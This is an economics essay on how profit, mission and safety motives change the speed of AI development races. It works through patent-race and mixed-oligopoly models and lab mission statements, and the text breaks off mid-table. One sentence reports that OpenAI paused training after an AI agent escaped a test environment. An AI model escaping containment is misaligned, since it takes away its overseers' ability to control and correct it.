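# Mission-driven and safety-motivated AI labs in the AI race: do motives other than profit slow it or speed it up?

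## What do race models assume firms want?

In a technology race, being first, or ahead, is worth more than coming second, so each competitor gains by going faster. Economists wrote the standard models of such races around 1980, with patents in mind, and later authors adapted them to artificial intelligence (AI). The competitors in these models are usually firms that want profit. Several of the companies building the most capable AI systems also state other aims, such as benefiting humanity or preventing a catastrophe. Such an aim might make a company race less hard than a pure profit-maximizer, or harder, depending on where the aim enters its calculation. The simplest case to start with is a race in which no firm has such an aim.

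### The patent race

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury 1979) models a number of identical firms that all want to make the same discovery. At the start, each firm decides how much to spend on research, which determines its rate of discovery, h. A firm with a rate of 0.2 a year has a little under a one-in-five chance of making the discovery in any given year. More spending raises the rate, though past some point each extra dollar adds less. The discovery date is random, and the first firm to succeed takes the whole prize.

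A firm's chance of being that winner is its own rate divided by the sum of all the firms' rates. Three equal firms have a third each. If one of them doubles its rate, its chance rises to a half and each rival's falls to a quarter, although the rivals are working exactly as hard as before. The firm also has to discount the prize for the wait. With V for the value of the prize on the day of discovery, a for the rivals' combined rate and r for the interest rate, the research is worth

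V × h / (h + a + r)

to the firm, minus what it spends. The firm picks the spending that makes the difference largest. The race is in equilibrium when every firm has done this and has guessed its rivals' spending correctly.

In Lee and Wilde's *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (1980), firms pay for research as they go and stop once somebody wins, instead of paying everything up front as in Loury's model. With this change, an extra rival makes each firm spend more rather than less. For a given number of firms, each still spends more than would be best for all of them together. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, likewise found that competition in research can carry innovation past the social optimum, and that a market may do its research too fast while taking too little risk. Risk here means gambling on uncertain research,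 not the danger of a disaster.

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) pointed out in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that in these races a firm's past research has no effect on its present chance of success, so no firm can pull ahead and all compete hard until the discovery. In their model, experience does affect the chance of success, and a firm that has fallen behind drops out unless it can jump past the leader.

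### Why each firm spends too much

When a firm raises its chance of winning, much of that gain comes at its rivals' expense, and the firm does not count their loss. This leads to excess research spending, which economists call common-pool overinvestment. Fishing boats that share one stock of fish have the same problem.

*Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (Doraszelski 2008) works through an example in which two firms compete for a prize of 0.23 (in billions of dollars, say) and the loser gets nothing. The interest rate is 5 percent a year, a firm's research effort equals its yearly rate of discovery, and the cost of effort rises with its square. Competing firms each choose an effort of 0.167, and the discovery takes three years on average. If they agreed on their efforts to maximize their combined value, each would choose 0.085 and the discovery would take nearly six years on average. Competition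 doubles the effort, almost quadruples yearly research spending, and lowers the firms' combined value by about 12 percent, from 0.146 to 0.128.

"Too much" here means too much for the firms. Their accounts leave out the buyers, who would like the discovery sooner, and the other industries that learn from it. Doraszelski cites case studies of 17 industrial innovations in which the median return to society was 56 percent a year and the median return to the innovator 25 percent. In an ordinary industry, then, a race that wastes the firms' money may still be too slow for everybody else. (Firms that pile up patents to block other people's research are an argument the other way.)

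### The win-lose gap

In Doraszelski's example, a firm's effort equals the winner's payoff minus the value of still being in the race, because that difference is what the firm gains by winning. The value of still being in the race depends on the rival. A firm with no rival will eventually get the prize, so it has little reason to hurry, and the formula gives an effort of only about 0.11. Against an equal rival, effort is 0.167. As a rival gets close to finishing, the value of still being in the race falls towards the loser's payoff, so effort rises towards 0.23, the winner's payoff minus the loser's.

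That last difference, a firm's payoff if it wins minus its payoff if a rival wins, is the win-lose gap. It measures the part of a firm's haste that comes from rivalry. Beath, Katsoulacos and Ulph (1989), in *Strategic R&D Policy*, called it the "competitive threat" and contrasted it with the "profit incentive", the reason a firm would have to innovate even without rivals. They argued that the outcome of a race depends on the relative strength of the two.

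For a firm that wants only profit, in a race where the winner takes everything, the gap between the winner's and loser's payoffs is the prize. The gap shrinks when losers can copy. In Doraszelski's second example, the loser imitates the winner immediately and for free, so both get 0.23 and the gap is zero. Each firm then puts in an effort of 0.073, although 0.129 would be best for the pair, because each would rather let the other do the work. Research competition therefore leads to overinvestment only if the winner ends up a good deal better off than the loser.

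Every race model needs a payoff for winning and a payoff for losing. Modelers normally assume profit by defining both payoffs in money, though the mathematics doesn't require it. Economists have also modeled races that include a welfare-maximizing public body, and the outcome differs from that of a race between private firms. Naseem (2002), *Essays on Mixed Oligopoly and Agricultural R&D*, does this for crop and genome research.

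A more general objective function (the formula for what a firm tries to maximize) could look like this:

own profit + a × (consumers' benefit) − b × (harm) + w × (1 if the firm wins, 0 if a rival does)

Here a, b and w are weights, and all three are zero for the textbook firm. To keep the last two terms from overlapping, let "harm" mean damage that would occur no matter who won, and let the w term cover everything the firm believes depends on who wins. The win-lose gap is now the value of the whole sum if the firm wins minus its value if a rival wins.

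A weight on consumers widens the gap if the firm expects to serve them better than its rival would, and narrows it if the rival would serve them better. A weight on harm may leave the gap unchanged, since harm that occurs whichever firm wins cancels out. The last term adds w directly to the gap. The value of w could be large for a lab that thinks a rival's victory would be more dangerous than its own, and would be negative for a lab that trusted the rival more than itself.

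Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, proved that if a catastrophe would harm every player equally, the harm cancels out of the choice between deploying now and waiting, so a larger catastrophe deters no one. The proof assumes that waiting makes a player no safer, because the rival will deploy anyway. If a firm's own haste adds to the danger, the harm still doesn't affect the difference between its payoffs from winning and losing, but the firm has a separate reason to go slowly.

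In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) modelled that second situation with three labs. A catastrophe that starts at any of them ends all three businesses, and each lab maximizes its discounted earnings multiplied by the chance that no catastrophe occurs. A lab that speeds up counts only a third of the danger it adds, but it keeps the whole benefit of arriving early and lowers the other two labs' chances of winning. The common-pool problem therefore applies to both the prize and the danger. With Gan's illustrative numbers, the racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A single research rule for all three, chosen to maximize their joint payoff, would stretch that to 69 months. The prize accounts for most of the difference, partly because Gan set the strength of the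 contest so that racing labs would put half of their computing power into research.

None of these labs has a mission. They want to avoid a catastrophe because it would end their earnings. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, also ask when profit-maximizing firms would voluntarily slow to a safe pace, and they note in a footnote that firms would find restraint easier if they also counted society's losses. Since ordinary labs fear disaster too, a safety-motivated lab would differ by giving weight to losses outside the firm or by having a view about who ought to win. The footnote covers only the weight on outside losses.

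### How rivals respond

The win-lose gap describes one firm's incentive, but the race as a whole also depends on how its rivals react. Firms' choices are strategic complements if the best response to a rival slowing down is to slow down too, and strategic substitutes if the best response is to speed up. Small changes in the setting can turn one into the other. Research efforts are substitutes in Loury's model and complements in Lee and Wilde's, although the models differ only in when firms pay for their research.

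*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives an AI example of complements. As two firms develop the technology, they raise the chance of a disaster that would end the profits of both. While that risk is low compared with the profit from further development, a firm continues whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, a firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. Fudenberg and Koh see the same preference in two remarks from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Executives risk little by making such remarks, and neither company had to act on them.

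Gan's three labs can be an example of substitutes. If one lab slows down slightly, the other two are more likely to win the prize, so they gain more from speeding up. They also have more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. They speed up if the prize is less than three times the value that each lab keeps whether it wins or not, and slow down if the prize is larger.

### Speed and risk

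Any such race can be judged by how soon the technology arrives and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe when it does. The patent models include only the first measure. In AI, the two need to be kept separate, because a later arrival can come with a higher risk of catastrophe.

In Gan's model, a race can become both faster and less dangerous. Suppose every lab has to raise the share of its computing power that goes to safety research from 5 to 25 percent. Better safety makes racing less risky, so the labs also raise the share for capability research from 50 to 75 percent, taking computing power away from serving customers. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, this shortens the wait from 18 months to about 16. The probability of catastrophe still falls, from 75 percent to about 54, because racing harder cancels only part of the safety gain. The starting figure of 75 percent is an assumption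 that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

Development can also be slower and more dangerous in Gan's model, which has two sources of danger. Training a model stronger than any before it adds danger with each step in capability, and having a dangerous model in use adds danger with each month. A lab that slows down spends more months at every level of capability, which increases the second kind of danger. The delay lowers the total only if safety researchers learn enough in the extra time to offset that increase. If they learn nothing, slower development raises the risk in Gan's calibration, whatever pace the labs start from.

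## What do AI labs say they want?

A mission-driven lab is an AI developer that states an aim other than profit. A safety-motivated lab is a mission-driven lab whose stated aim is to reduce the danger from advanced AI. Nearly all the leading developers are mission-driven by this definition, so the label alone does little to predict how hard a lab will race. That depends more on which term of the lab's objective function its aim would change.

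### Four kinds of aim

The most common aim is to spread the benefits of AI widely, which means giving weight to consumers' interests and producing more. OpenAI's 2018 Charter gives its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity", and defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI (2026) repeated that mission in a policy agenda in June. OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), added the goal of putting "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible" in *Our principles*. Google DeepMind similarly aims to ensure that AI "benefits everyone" and helps to solve humanity's biggest challenges, as quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025). Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta would bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone.

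An aim like this can easily speed a lab up. Altman gives it as the reason OpenAI buys "huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small". A lab can use that compute to train its next model as well as to serve customers.

Avoiding harm calls for more caution. Anthropic describes its mission as "ensuring a safe transition through transformative AI". Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, announced at its launch that a safe superintelligence would be its only product. OpenAI also aims to avoid harm, and Altman's principles include minimizing it and "erring on the side of caution in the face of uncertainty". How much caution that means depends on how much weight a lab gives to avoiding harm, which the labs don't publish. Altman gave a hint in October 2026, when he told Politico that the world should accept some harm from AI because of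 its benefits (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world “should accept some harm from AI”*).

Some developers want to get there for the sake of science or prestige. Elon Musk launched xAI, now part of his rocket company SpaceX, in 2023 with the goal of understanding the true nature of the universe. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, told interviewers in 2023 and 2024 that curiosity about AGI mattered more to the company than quick profit, and that China should contribute to the frontier instead of following others. Pure curiosity is no reason to hurry past a rival, because an answer is just as interesting when somebody else finds it. Credit is different. Only the winner gets it, so it makes the prize larger than the money alone. (The statements from Meta, Safe Superintelligence, xAI and DeepSeek all date from 2025 or earlier, which makes them weaker guides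 to late 2026 than those of OpenAI and Anthropic.)

The last kind of aim is to win so that a particular rival doesn't. It rarely appears in mission statements, but it comes up in speeches and fundraising. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI #16*, a commentary on a New Yorker profile of Altman, that Altman persuaded Musk to fund OpenAI by arguing that Google should not be the one to build AI. Stan (2026) reported in *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* that by July 2026 Altman was casting the race as one between democracies and authoritarians. A preference like this widens the win-lose gap. If a lab has this preference because it believes the rival's win would be more dangerous than its own, the extra incentive is a saviour premium.

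Altman has also proposed a way to narrow the gap. In April 2026, he wrote on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things", and that the answer is to share the technology so that nobody has the ring (quoted in Euronews, 2026). In a race model, full sharing would work like free imitation, which cuts the gap to zero. Selling access to an AI model shares much less, because customers still can't build the next one.

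### Opposite pulls in one statement

Most labs have several of these aims at once. In its Charter, OpenAI worries about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", which is a reason to slow down. A few lines later, it says it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would not be enough, and this gives it a reason to keep up with whoever is ahead.

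More recent documents have the same tension. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published on November 30, 2026, starts from the belief that AI should empower people and leave them in control. Altman and Brockman give this belief as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also praise competition for driving progress and helping prevent a concentration of power. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, but that they did not say where the first limit should be or who would check that labs obeyed it.

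Anthropic says on its home page that it wants to secure AI's benefits and mitigate its risks. Its statement of values, *Making AI systems you can rely on*, combines a willingness to be "very bold" with a warning of unprecedented risks to humanity. In an October 2026 prospectus for a sale of shares, the company told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). After a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. He also concluded that Anthropic will not practice pacing on its own, that is, deliberately hold capability growth to a speed that safety work can match.

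A lab can, without hypocrisy, want everyone to go slowly because it fears harm and also want to go faster than a rival because it fears the rival will win. Which fear matters more depends on how much the lab cares about each outcome and what it believes about its competitors.

A shared mission does not end a rivalry either. If OpenAI and Anthropic each expected the other to serve humanity equally well, the mission would give them no reason to care which one won, leaving only profit and prestige to race for. In practice, they compete so hard that the generative AI boom might have come later without them, according to Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), though that is a reporter's judgment and nobody has measured the effect.

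### The promise to stop and assist

In its Charter, OpenAI commits "to stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI also promises to consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others to build safe and beneficial AGI. It therefore claims not to mind who wins, as long as the winner is careful. If so, the mission adds nothing to the win-lose gap when the rival is careful. The profit part of the gap remains, and OpenAI would have to give up that profit to keep its promise.

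Doraszelski's model of a race between two firms, which takes three years on average, illustrates the effect. If one firm stops, the other has less reason to hurry, and the expected wait grows to about nine years. If the first firm also assists, the partners would take nearly six years at the pace that maximized their combined value, but still only three if each kept working as hard as before. Stopping and assisting therefore removes a reason to hurry, but it causes a delay only if the partners choose to slow down. They would also still be racing against any third lab.

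The promise could also affect the race before anyone triggers it. A rival that expected OpenAI to keep it would have a reason to become visibly careful, so as to qualify, but also a reason to speed up, because a rival that gets close first gains OpenAI's help and no longer has to compete with it. OpenAI doesn't have to do anything under the promise while it is in the lead.

The hardest condition to meet is probably that the rival be safety-conscious, because OpenAI judges whether it is. Anthropic would be an obvious candidate, but in November 2026 Altman said he did not know whether its AI development was safe (Katz, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*). A lab that races because it distrusts its rivals will seldom find one it trusts enough to help, so the promise is least likely to apply where the saviour premium is largest.

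OpenAI's investors were another obstacle. When OpenAI wrote the Charter, Anthropic's Dario Amodei worked there, and his notes show that he argued for the clause, according to Tech Brew. When Microsoft was about to invest in 2019, he made keeping the clause his top safety demand. Altman agreed, but Amodei then found that the deal let Microsoft block any merger by OpenAI. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled in the New Yorker profile, which Mowshowitz quotes. Altman says he does not remember the confrontation that followed. Amodei is not a neutral witness, since he went on to found a competitor. The veto on mergers would also still have left OpenAI free to help a rival in other ways.

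There is no public record of OpenAI invoking the clause. It came closest in November 2023, when its board had just fired Altman and approached Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic. But the approach was part of an attempt to hire Amodei as chief executive, according to a source cited in *OpenAI's Board Approached Anthropic About Merger*, and he quickly turned the job down. The New Yorker suggested that the moment to stop competing had arguably come by June 2025, when Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started". That seems a loose reading of the clause, which also requires another project to be ahead.

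Euronews took Altman's principles of April 2026 to mean that OpenAI will no longer step aside. The principles do omit the promise to step aside. Altman expects only "periods" in which OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. But OpenAI still had the Charter, including the promise, on its website in June 2026. The promise seems to have been dormant by then, though OpenAI had not formally withdrawn it.

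### Profit as the rival explanation

Even a lab that wanted only money would have good reasons to write a mission statement, which costs almost nothing and can attract staff, donors and friendly regulators. According to Mowshowitz's account of the New Yorker profile, OpenAI's noble purpose was a key selling point for early recruits, some of whom took large pay cuts. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, called the promise "a pretty effective retention tool". Four people who worked on or closely with the team estimated that it actually received one to two percent.

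A lab's legal purpose is also weak evidence of its motives. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) argue that such a company can use its public purpose as a pretext while pursuing profit, and that the law would do little to stop it.

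Statements of purpose are also easy to change. In 2017 Altman said OpenAI was a nonprofit because "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders", a remark that Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes against the company's later plans. OpenAI recapitalized as a for-profit company in October 2025, and by then its mission no longer included the word "safely", as Gioino (2026) notes in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. That change is smaller than it sounds, because the new wording in the tax filings compared by Willison (2026) in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* is a single sentence that closely matches the mission in the 2018 Charter. Anthropic's legal purpose has changed less. According to Willison (2026), its 2021 incorporation papers committed it to developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's "cultural, social and technological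 improvement", and the later version replaced that phrase with "long-term benefit".

Felstead argues that, whatever the labs say, they are private companies with an incentive to beat their competitors and gain market share. This incentive explains a lot of what they do, including their fast product releases and enormous pay packages. It can even explain calls for restraint, since firms that overspend on a race could all gain from an agreement to slow down. When OpenAI revealed in September 2026 that it had spent weeks working with Anthropic and Google on safety, many people suspected ulterior motives, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026).

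Profit explains OpenAI's early years less well. Its founders chose a nonprofit, a structure poorly suited to making them rich, and Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI might wipe out humanity. Mowshowitz, otherwise a harsh critic, thinks Altman was candid about the danger for longer than was good for business. But he isn't certain the candor hurt the business, because OpenAI depended on employees who thought it an especially noble place to work.

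A company can also want both profit and its mission. A lab that believes it has to build the most capable AI to do any good needs revenue and computing power as much as a profit-maximizer does, so the two will often behave alike. They are easier to tell apart when the mission requires a commercial sacrifice that would not pay off, but such cases are hard to find. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a test environment, and Constantin quotes its statement that this came "at a real competitive cost". A company that cared only about profit might have paused too, since another escape could have driven away customers and brought in regulators.

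## What happens when one racer maximizes social welfare?

The mixed aims of AI labs are hard to model, but economists have studied a purer case, in which one firm tries to maximize the total benefit to everybody and its rivals maximize only profit. They call a market with a few sellers of both kinds a mixed oligopoly. The welfare-maximizing firm counts its own profit, its rivals' profits and the benefit to consumers equally. Much of its restraint in a race comes from counting its rivals' profits, which firms don't usually do. No leading AI lab claims to count them, although OpenAI's promise to stop competing and start assisting would have a similar effect.

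### State-owned firms

The welfare-maximizer in this literature is usually a state-owned company. Poyago-Theotoky (2024), in *Mixed Oligopoly and Public Enterprises*, traces the idea to Merrill and Schneider, who argued in 1966 that a government could improve a market with weak competition by running one of its firms, a middle course between owning the whole industry and regulating it. Private firms with few competitors hold back output to keep the price up, and a public firm can lower the price by producing more. In their 1990 survey of the field, De Fraja and Delbono defined a mixed oligopoly more loosely, as a market with few sellers in which at least one has a different objective from the rest, so a private company with a mission could qualify.

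De Fraja and Delbono had shown in 1989 that a public firm can also lower welfare. In a small example of their model, four firms make the same product. The price is 42 minus total output, and each firm's costs are half the square of its own output, so every further unit costs it more than the last. If all four maximize profit, each makes 7 units and the price is 14. If one of them maximizes welfare instead, it expands to 12 units, where its last unit costs as much as buyers will pay for it. The other three cut back to 6 units each, and the price falls to 12.

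Buyers gain from the lower price, but the public firm produces too much of the output. Its last unit costs 12 to make, and a private firm could have made one more for about 6. The sum of profits and consumers' benefit falls slightly, from 686 to 684, even though the public firm is trying to maximize it. With only one private rival, the public firm would raise the sum from 551 to 564.

The public firm goes wrong because it takes its rivals' output as given and doesn't allow for cheaper producers cutting back when it expands. If it set its output first and let the others respond, it couldn't do any harm, since it could always stick to the 7 units it made as a private firm. It would in fact choose about 9, and the sum would rise to 689. (Matsumura concluded in 1998, for a market with one private rival, that such a firm should put some extra weight on its own profit, which is another way to hold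 it back.)

### A public firm in a patent race

In *Regulating Innovative Activity* (working paper 1991, journal article 1993), Delbono and Denicolò model a patent race in which a welfare-maximizing public firm replaces one of two private firms, to reduce common-pool overinvestment. Both firms then invest less than two private firms would, and the innovation comes later, but welfare is higher.

Naseem sets out the payoffs behind this result. With V for the prize, h for a firm's rate of discovery, a for its rival's rate and r for the interest rate, the private firm maximizes

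(V × h − its own research costs) / (h + a + r)

and the public firm maximizes

(V × (h + a) − both firms' research costs) / (h + a + r).

The public firm values the prize equally whichever firm wins, so its win-lose gap is zero. It still does research because it wants society to have the innovation early, but it has no reason to pursue the prize at its rival's expense.

In Doraszelski's example, two private firms each chose an effort of 0.167 and took three years on average. If a public firm replaces one of them, and the innovation is worth as much to society as the prize of 0.23, the public firm chooses an effort of 0.093 and the private firm 0.151. The average wait grows to 4.1 years. The combined value of the research rises from 0.128 to 0.138, out of a possible 0.146, so one welfare-maximizer recovers a little more than half of the value the race wastes.

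As before, each firm's effort equals the prize minus the value of still being in the race, which is about 0.08 for the private firm. The public firm values the continuing race at 0.138, because a discovery by its rival would be just as good, so it makes less effort. Facing a slower rival, the private firm also reduces its effort. But most of the delay comes directly from the public firm. If the private firm's effort had stayed at 0.167, the wait would have been about three years and ten months, only three months shorter.

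One welfare-maximizer has less influence in a more crowded race. In the same example, three private firms would take 1.8 years on average to make the discovery. If one of them became a welfare-maximizer, the discovery would take 2.2 years, compared with 4.6 at the best pace for all three. The welfare-maximizer now eliminates less than a third of the waste, because the two remaining private firms keep the race close to its old pace. It doesn't make matters worse, though, as a public firm could in De Fraja and Delbono's market.

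The result also depends on how much of the prize the winner can keep. In a 1998 model, Poyago-Theotoky let the private firm copy a public discovery freely. Under that assumption, with the innovation still worth 0.23 in total, the private firm in Doraszelski's example would cut its effort to 0.068 and leave more of the work to the public firm, which would choose 0.086. The innovation would take 6.5 years on average, longer than the nearly six that would be best.

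Copying has to be very easy before the private firm behaves like this. In a numerical example from Naseem, the private firm responds to more public research by doing more of its own, unless copying would bring it at least 89 percent of the prize. Naseem also considers a private firm that must do its own research before it can copy anyone else's. Under fairly strong assumptions, this firm always does more research when the public firm does, partly to win and partly to get better at copying.

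Ishibashi and Matsumura (2006), in *R&D competition between public and private sectors*, let a public research institute and a private firm choose both how big an innovation to aim for and how much to spend on research. According to Poyago-Theotoky's summary, the institute aims for a smaller innovation and spends more on research than would be best for society. Basak and Wang (2019), in *Cournot vs. Bertrand in mixed markets with R&D*, also describe the result as overspending by the public firm. A mission could therefore change what a firm tries to build as well as how fast it works.

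A public firm can overspend and still show the restraint that Delbono and Denicolò describe. In Doraszelski's example, the public firm's effort of 0.093 is far below that of the private firm it replaces but above 0.085, the effort that would be best for each of two firms. The public firm could do slightly better by committing in advance to about 0.075, because the private firm would see this and cut back further. The public firm cannot induce that cut when both firms choose at the same time.

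### A race with one attempt

Delbono and Denicolò assumed that the innovation is worth exactly as much to society as the prize is to the winner. Many innovations are worth more because buyers and imitators also benefit, while others are worth less because they harm people outside the race. The assumption is easy to vary in a simpler race.

Two firms get one attempt each at an innovation. A firm chooses its probability of success, x, and pays x²/2 for it, so each extra point of probability costs more than the last. A firm that succeeds alone wins a prize of 0.8. If both succeed, a coin toss decides who gets it. Against a rival with success probability y, a firm therefore wins with probability x(1 − y/2), and its expected profit is

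0.8 × x(1 − y/2) − x²/2.

This is highest at x = 0.8 − 0.4y. Two profit-maximizers both choose 0.57, which gives an 82 percent chance that at least one succeeds.

Now let one of them maximize welfare instead, with S for the innovation's total value to society, including the winner's prize. The total to maximize is

S × (x + y − xy) − x²/2 − y²/2,

where x + y − xy is the chance that at least one firm succeeds. The welfare-maximizer's best choice is x = S(1 − y), since its own success only matters to society if the rival fails. Solving this together with the rival's rule gives the following results.

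| Value to society (S) | Welfare-maximizer's x | Rival's x | Chance of innovation | Welfare | Welfare with two profit-maximizers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, equal to the prize | 0.24 | 0.71 | 78% | 0.343 | 0.327 |
| 1.6, double the prize | 0.89 | 0.44 | 94% | 1.007 | 0.980 |
| 0.4, half the prize | 0.10 | 0.76 | 78% | 0.019 | 0.000 |

When the innovation is worth as much to society as the prize, the welfare-maximizer holds back, as in Delbono and Denicolò's race. When it is worth twice as much, the same firm tries much harder than a profit-maximizer would. The common-pool problem leads profit-maximizers to do too much research, but they also have a reason to do too little, because they can't collect all the benefit they create. In this example, the two effects cancel when the innovation is worth one and two-thirds times the prize. A welfare-maximizer slows down below that point and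 speeds up above it.

Ordinary industries may often be above that point, judging by the case studies that Doraszelski cites, although those compare rates of return, not total values. *University-firm competition in basic research and university funding policy* has a similar condition for a university competing with a company. The university's public funding must exceed the profit that motivates a company for the pair to invest more in basic research than two companies would.

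The case for speeding up can be even stronger without a race. In Basak and Wang's model, both firms do research to lower their own production costs, and neither can take a prize from the other. The public firm invests more than the private one, about 40 percent more if they compete by choosing how much to produce and their products are moderately close substitutes. The public firm also makes more units, so each cut in unit cost saves it more money.

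This can reverse if the public firm has a different aim. In a 1994 model by Nett, the public firm tries to sell as much as it can without making a loss, instead of maximizing welfare. The private firm invests more in cutting costs because it has to survive against a very aggressive seller. An AI lab that mainly wanted as many users as possible would be more like Nett's public firm than Delbono and Denicolò's.

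### How much restraint the rival cancels

The case most relevant to dangerous technology is when the innovation is worth less to society than to the winner. If S is 0.4, the winner gains 0.8 and everybody else loses 0.4. Under an agreement binding both firms, each would choose a 0.29 probability of innovating, for a 49 percent chance of innovation overall. A lone welfare-maximizer cuts its probability further, to 0.10, but its rival raises its own to 0.76, so the overall chance is still 78 percent. Welfare improves by only a sixth as much as it would under the agreement.

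The rival's reaction offsets most of the welfare-maximizer's restraint. When the innovation is worth as much as the prize, the welfare-maximizer cuts its probability of innovating from 0.57 to 0.24. If the rival did not react, the chance that at least one of them innovates would fall from 82 to 67 percent. But the rival raises its own probability to 0.71, which brings the chance back up to 78 percent and reverses about 70 percent of the drop.

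If the welfare-maximizer drops out, the rival has nobody to compete against and chooses 0.80. The chance of innovation is then 80 percent, slightly more than when the welfare-maximizer stays in and holds back. Dropping out also lowers welfare in all three cases in the table. No choice by the welfare-maximizer can bring the chance of innovation below 77.5 percent, because its rival does more when it does less.

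A tax would work far better here because it would change both firms' incentives instead of just one's. If the government took enough of the prize to leave the winner with 0.33 instead of 0.8, two ordinary profit-maximizers would both choose 0.29, exactly what the agreement would require. Something similar happens in the markets for ordinary goods where economists first studied public firms. Poyago-Theotoky describes a line of results, starting with White in 1996, in which the right subsidy for every firm makes it irrelevant whether one of them is public. There are exceptions, for instance when the public and private firms have different costs.

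The rival also offsets the welfare-maximizer's choice when the welfare-maximizer tries harder, but this matters less. When the innovation is worth double the prize, the welfare-maximizer raises its probability of success to 0.89 and its rival lowers its own from 0.57 to 0.44. If the rival had stayed at 0.57, the chance of innovation would have been 95 percent instead of 94. The rival's response has little effect because the welfare-maximizer is very likely to succeed on its own, whereas a firm that wants to prevent the innovation needs its rival to fail too.

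### Why the rival slows in one race and speeds up in the other

In the patent race, the private firm eased off when its rival did, so the two firms' efforts were strategic complements. In the race with one attempt, the private firm tried harder when its rival eased off, so their efforts were strategic substitutes. The responses differ because a firm can postpone its work in the patent race but not in the race with one attempt.

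With only one attempt, the private firm has no reason to save effort for later, so its effort depends only on how much a success would be worth. That value is lower when the rival is more likely to succeed too, because the two would then toss a coin for the prize. A success is worth 0.57 on average against a rival with a success probability of 0.57, and 0.71 against a welfare-maximizer with a probability of 0.24. The private firm therefore spends more to raise its own probability of success when it faces the welfare-maximizer.

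In the patent race, a firm that doesn't make the discovery this year can try again next year if nobody else has made it. Research is also cheaper when the firm spreads it out, because costs rise with the square of effort, but spreading it out is riskier against a fast rival than a slow one. When the public firm slows down, the private firm's place in the race becomes more valuable, rising from 0.064 to 0.080 in Doraszelski's example, so the private firm has less to gain from finishing right away.

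This is also why the timing of payments made such a difference between the two classic patent models. Loury's firms are like those with a single attempt, and Lee and Wilde's are like those in Delbono and Denicolò's model.

AI labs are probably somewhere in between. They sign contracts for data centers years ahead, much as Loury's firms commit their spending at the start, but they can decide from month to month how much of their computing power goes into the next system. A lab's response to a rival's restraint also depends on how long it expects the race to last. A lab that thinks the next year or two will settle who wins has little reason to save its effort for later, so it would see the restraint as a chance to get ahead, while one that expects a long contest could take it as a chance to slow down too.

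None of these races includes a catastrophe that becomes more likely as firms hurry. In the race with one attempt, the harm comes from the innovation itself, no matter how carefully the winner developed it. If haste adds to the danger, a slower rival also makes the future safer for everyone still racing, which can change how a private firm responds to a cautious public AI lab.

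## Why can a firm that cares about consumers compete harder?

In the patent race, the welfare-maximizing firm held back in large part because it counted its rivals' profits. What economists call a socially concerned firm counts only its own profit and the benefit to consumers, so it doesn't have that reason to hold back. It wants buyers to get more and pay less, so it produces more than a pure profit-maximizer would, and rivals who expect this produce less. As a result, it can earn more profit than if it had cared only about profit.

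### Two firms in one market

The usual measure of the benefit to consumers is consumer surplus, the most that buyers would have paid for what they bought minus what they actually paid. Suppose two firms make the same product at the same cost per unit, and choose at the same time how much to make. Price minus cost equals 1 minus their total output, which makes consumer surplus half the square of total output. Firm 2 wants only profit, while firm 1 maximizes

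own profit + θ × consumer surplus.

With a weight θ of 0.2, firm 1 would give up as much as 20 cents of profit to make buyers a dollar better off.

Firm 2's best output is half of what firm 1 leaves room for, so it makes half a unit less for every extra unit firm 1 makes. When both firms choose their best output, firm 1 makes (1 + θ)/(3 − θ) and firm 2 makes (1 − θ)/(3 − θ).

| Weight on consumers | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output | Price minus cost | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
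|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
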